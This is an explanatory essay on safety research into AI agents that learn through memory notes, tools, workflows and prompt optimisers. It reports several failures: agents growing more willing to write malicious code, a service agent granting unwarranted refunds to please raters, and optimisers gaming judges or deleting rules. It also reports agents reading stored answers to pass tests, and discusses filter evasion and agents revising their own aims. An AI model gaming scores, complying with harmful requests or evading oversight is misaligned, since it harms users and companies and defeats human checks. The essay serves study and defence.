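The three written routes also made agents less safe. The table gives Shao and colleagues' results in per cent, before and after the change and with a simple fix, which in each case was an added instruction:

| Route and measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refuses to write malicious code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
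| Memory: acts badly because of past ratings | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Tools: refuses to adopt malicious code from the internet | – | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow: refuses to write malicious code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

For the first row, a coding agent worked through 50 ordinary programming problems over three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 without its notes but only 87 with them. The prompt containing the notes also encouraged the agent to use them for its current task, so the notes alone may not explain the whole drop. The researchers' fix was to tell the agent that memories were only for reference and that it had to make its own decision.

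In the workflow test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved harmless coding problems. The final workflow made three attempts at each task and chose the best. When the task was to write malware, this step tended to choose the most complete program. Even without that preference, three attempts give an agent more chances to comply. If the agent had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing on each attempt, it would refuse all three times in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. That is close to the 5.6% refusal rate that Shao and colleagues measured, although attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent.

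In one test, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and later reused it in a job where security mattered. On average across eight models, the agents handled 65.5% of these second jobs unsafely. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself had a vulnerability, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The test doesn't show that reuse caused the problem, because code written from scratch for the second job might have had the same flaws.

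In one example, the failure depended on an agent reusing its own tool. The agent wrote the tool to remove names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer records, then applied it to medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the tool for use on customer records.

In the other test, the agents decided whether to adopt software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when told to assess each project's safety first.

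### A refund that earned a high rating

The second row of the table concerns agents that learn to please whoever scores them. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, one model played a customer-service agent while another played the customers and rated its replies. Before each reply, the agent saw how often each type of action had earned a high rating, with examples. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

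A single rating can have this effect if the agent compares success rates. Suppose it has explained the returns policy 40 times and received a high rating for 30 of those replies, a success rate of 75%. It then gives its first refund and receives a high rating, so refunds have a success rate of 100%. If the agent prefers the action with the highest success rate, it will offer the next customer a refund too, and that customer will probably also be pleased. Each refund strengthens the case for another, because the agent's memory doesn't include what refunds cost the company or whether the customers were entitled to them.

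RL on the same ratings could learn the same preference, but one misleading rating would usually change the weights only a little. The simulation followed only one service agent, so it doesn't show how often such sudden changes happen.

The 71.8% figure comes from a larger test with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, a medical agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing, because its memories included good ratings for reassurance. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memories. But the researchers wrote those memories by hand, and the customer service agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test shows how strongly misleading memories can affect an agent, but not how often agents collect such memories in practice.

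### Harmless notes that lead to harmful actions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave harmful requests to agents that had collected their own memories from harmless web and household tasks. The agents were built on seven models, whose weights stayed fixed. On all three safety tests, every model carried out more of the harmful requests with its memories than without them. On BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, the average share of requests carried out rose from 47% to 59%.

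Making a prompt longer can change a model's behaviour regardless of what the added text says. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. Across the five models they tested this way on BrowserART, the average was 41% before learning, 53% with notes and 43% with the extra instructions. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the notes.

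The notes mostly described how to complete tasks, such as opening a container and putting something inside. Zhao and colleagues think this advice makes agents more inclined to act and less inclined to refuse. The more notes an agent retrieved at once, the more often it behaved unsafely, even though each note was harmless by itself.

Some of the increase came from greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm. Among the household cases in which notes turned a safe result into an unsafe one, 18% to 39%, depending on the model, involved notes that had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents may already have been willing to do the harmful task but failed at it without the notes.

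Adding examples of refusals to the agents' memory reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. A company could easily miss one of these problems if it measured only unsafe behaviour or only task completion.

Written learning is easier to correct when something goes wrong. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for unsafe changes in memory, reports that harmful behaviour drops substantially when the agent no longer has the memory. Developers can undo weight training by restoring an older copy of the model, but they lose everything it has learned since. With notes, they can remove one suspicious batch and keep the rest. Shao and colleagues used different models and tests for the four routes, so their results don't show whether written changes or weight updates do more damage in the first place.

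### Better scores without better work

Researchers had already studied reward hacking without weight updates before these experiments. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 improve college application essays over five rounds. In one role it scored and criticised an essay, and in another it rewrote the essay in response. People scored the versions by the same criteria. GPT-3.5's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

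When a copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different amounts of that conversation. Sharing context seems to have led both into the same mistakes. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, but Pan and colleagues left the effect of model size to future work.

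*Honesty to Subterfuge* contrasts its result with a 2024 study of feedback loops by Alexander Pan and others. In that study, a model revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets became more toxic. The score measured engagement correctly but left out something people cared about. *Honesty to Subterfuge* went further and showed that GPT-4o could learn to game its task specifications purely by reflecting on repeated attempts.

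The problem persists with newer models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review and code assessment. In one case, the model judging explanations favoured certain legal terms, and an optimiser detected this and added an instruction to use them to the executor's prompt. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the executor was no better at finding defects. In another case, a data-processing error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser treated the executor's correct objection as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the executor's prompt.

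This account shows that two equally readable changes can differ greatly in how easy they are to catch. A lawyer would probably notice that the tax rules were missing, but an instruction to use standard legal terms looks like good advice. The account is one engineer's and covers small test sets, most of them run only once, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

A toy calculation in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests that neither weight training nor prompting is always more vulnerable to a flawed score. A system chooses among five answers, and their average true quality starts at 0.31. One method, standing in for weight training, can shift the answers' probabilities freely, while the other, standing in for prompting, can shift them only in a limited way. When the score overrates rare bad answers, average quality ends at 0.40 with the flexible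 method and 0.60 with the limited one. When the score overrates a bad answer that is already common, quality falls to 0.04 with the limited method. Real prompts don't work like the limited method, but the calculation shows why restricting an optimiser isn't enough if the exploit is already close to the system's usual behaviour.

Someone may also corrupt the feedback on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that prompt optimisers are much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated queries. Manipulated feedback raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 48 percentage points. For one type of attack, a simple defence cut the increase from 23 points to 7. Developers therefore need to protect the comments and scores an optimiser receives at least as carefully as the tasks it practises on.

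### Agents that reconsider their aims

In all these cases, the agent went wrong on an ordinary task because of its notes or score. Some alignment researchers also worry that a system that reasons about its own goals could change them. Today's safety training mostly makes good behaviour more likely and harder to disrupt, but it doesn't establish that a model would keep the same aims after thinking about them at length.

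The argument has four steps. First, long projects require an agent to notice when an approach is failing and return to the larger goal, as when a mathematician abandons a lemma and looks for another route to the theorem. Second, this habit is useful in almost every kind of work, so an agent that learns it will probably apply it widely. Third, the agent may apply it to its own instructions and ask whether obeying its developers is the best way to achieve what it values. Fourth, its values may conflict with each other, as people's moral intuitions do, and it may resolve the conflict in a way its developers did not expect.

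Deliberate learning could make such a change last, because the agent might write its conclusion into its standing notes. People could then discover the change by reading those notes, provided the agent stated its conclusion openly.

Even supporters of the argument doubt that all four steps hold. It relies heavily on intuitions about how minds work, and people are a partial counterexample. They constantly abandon failing approaches to small problems, yet many spend years in a career or degree they would give up if they thought about it. One reply is that people usually reconsider a plan after it fails, and an AI working on very hard problems would fail more often, even in its main plans.

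Researchers have proposed testing the steps separately. They could copy an agent partway through a task, make one copy reconsider its plan, and see whether it changes the plan. This would show how well the agent already judges when to reconsider. They could then check whether it also judges this well in kinds of work it wasn't trained for.

A third test would check whether blocking a line of thought works. Suppose an agent has to find the prime factors of 30, and a filter prevents it from writing any factor that isn't prime. After dividing by 2, it can't write "15". If it writes "fifteen" instead, it has found a way around the filter, and a filter on thoughts about its goals might fail in the same way. Researchers would also need to test whether long-term blocking makes the agent worse at its work.

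Deliberation might also help keep an agent's aims stable. Before the agent takes an important action, adopts a new subgoal or changes its memory, a fresh copy of the model could check the decision against written principles. Developers have commercial reasons to build this check because it could also prevent expensive mistakes. They could make it more thorough when more is at stake. Pan and colleagues found that their judge was more accurate when it hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which supports using a fresh copy.

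But a fresh copy still has the same weights and may share the agent's blind spots. The idea's supporters don't know whether it would work on much more capable systems. RL may make a model's written reasoning a poor guide to its actual reasons. It also isn't clear how to make an agent accept a reviewer's veto rather than look for a way around it. A careless review could also give people false confidence. In one of Wahi's examples, a model judging code that silently discarded every error understood what the code did, but praised this as "defensive" and gave the code four out of five.

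### Who reads the notes

Reviewing everything agents write can take a lot of time. Suppose a company's agents complete 200 jobs a day and write three notes after each. At 30 seconds per note, checking all 600 would take one person five hours a day. Checking a random sample is faster but can miss rare problems. If one note in 500 is harmful, a sample of 100 will contain no harmful notes about 82% of the time.

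Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that individually harmless notes made agents less safe. Reading every note wouldn't solve this problem. Their agents retrieved three notes at each step, and 1,000 notes can form about 166 million sets of three, more than a reviewer can consider. The same difficulty arises with a long series of edits to a prompt. Wahi points out that limiting the size of each edit doesn't limit how much the prompt changes over many rounds.

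People can still catch obvious failures by reading the changes. One of Wahi's optimisers replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 every time. That score happened to be slightly closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the system selected the placeholder as its best version. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it, though the paper also lists the incident among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed.

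Those checks now run before another model reviews the edit, and the reviewer can't overrule them. For instance, they reject edits that add too many examples or tell the executor to read files it shouldn't. Wahi also includes test cases that no honest agent could pass, because the official answer is absurd. This practice began by accident, when agents scored 100% on a contract test by reading stored answers. The official answer in one case flagged an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and the agents' matching answer exposed the cheating. Without access to the answers, the same system scored 68.1%.

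Shao and colleagues recommend recording every change an agent makes to itself, keeping a safe earlier version to return to, and running safety tests before a change takes effect. When the change is to the agent's memory, this means testing the agent with all its notes, including on harmful requests unrelated to its usual work. People could then focus on the notes the agent had retrieved when it failed.

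The experiments with self-changing agents measured the agents' behavior but did not test whether a person reading their notes would have seen the danger. A company could test this with its own reviewers by mixing known harmful notes into a large batch of ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers find. It would also need to include sets of notes that are harmful only in combination, since reviewers are most likely to approve those.
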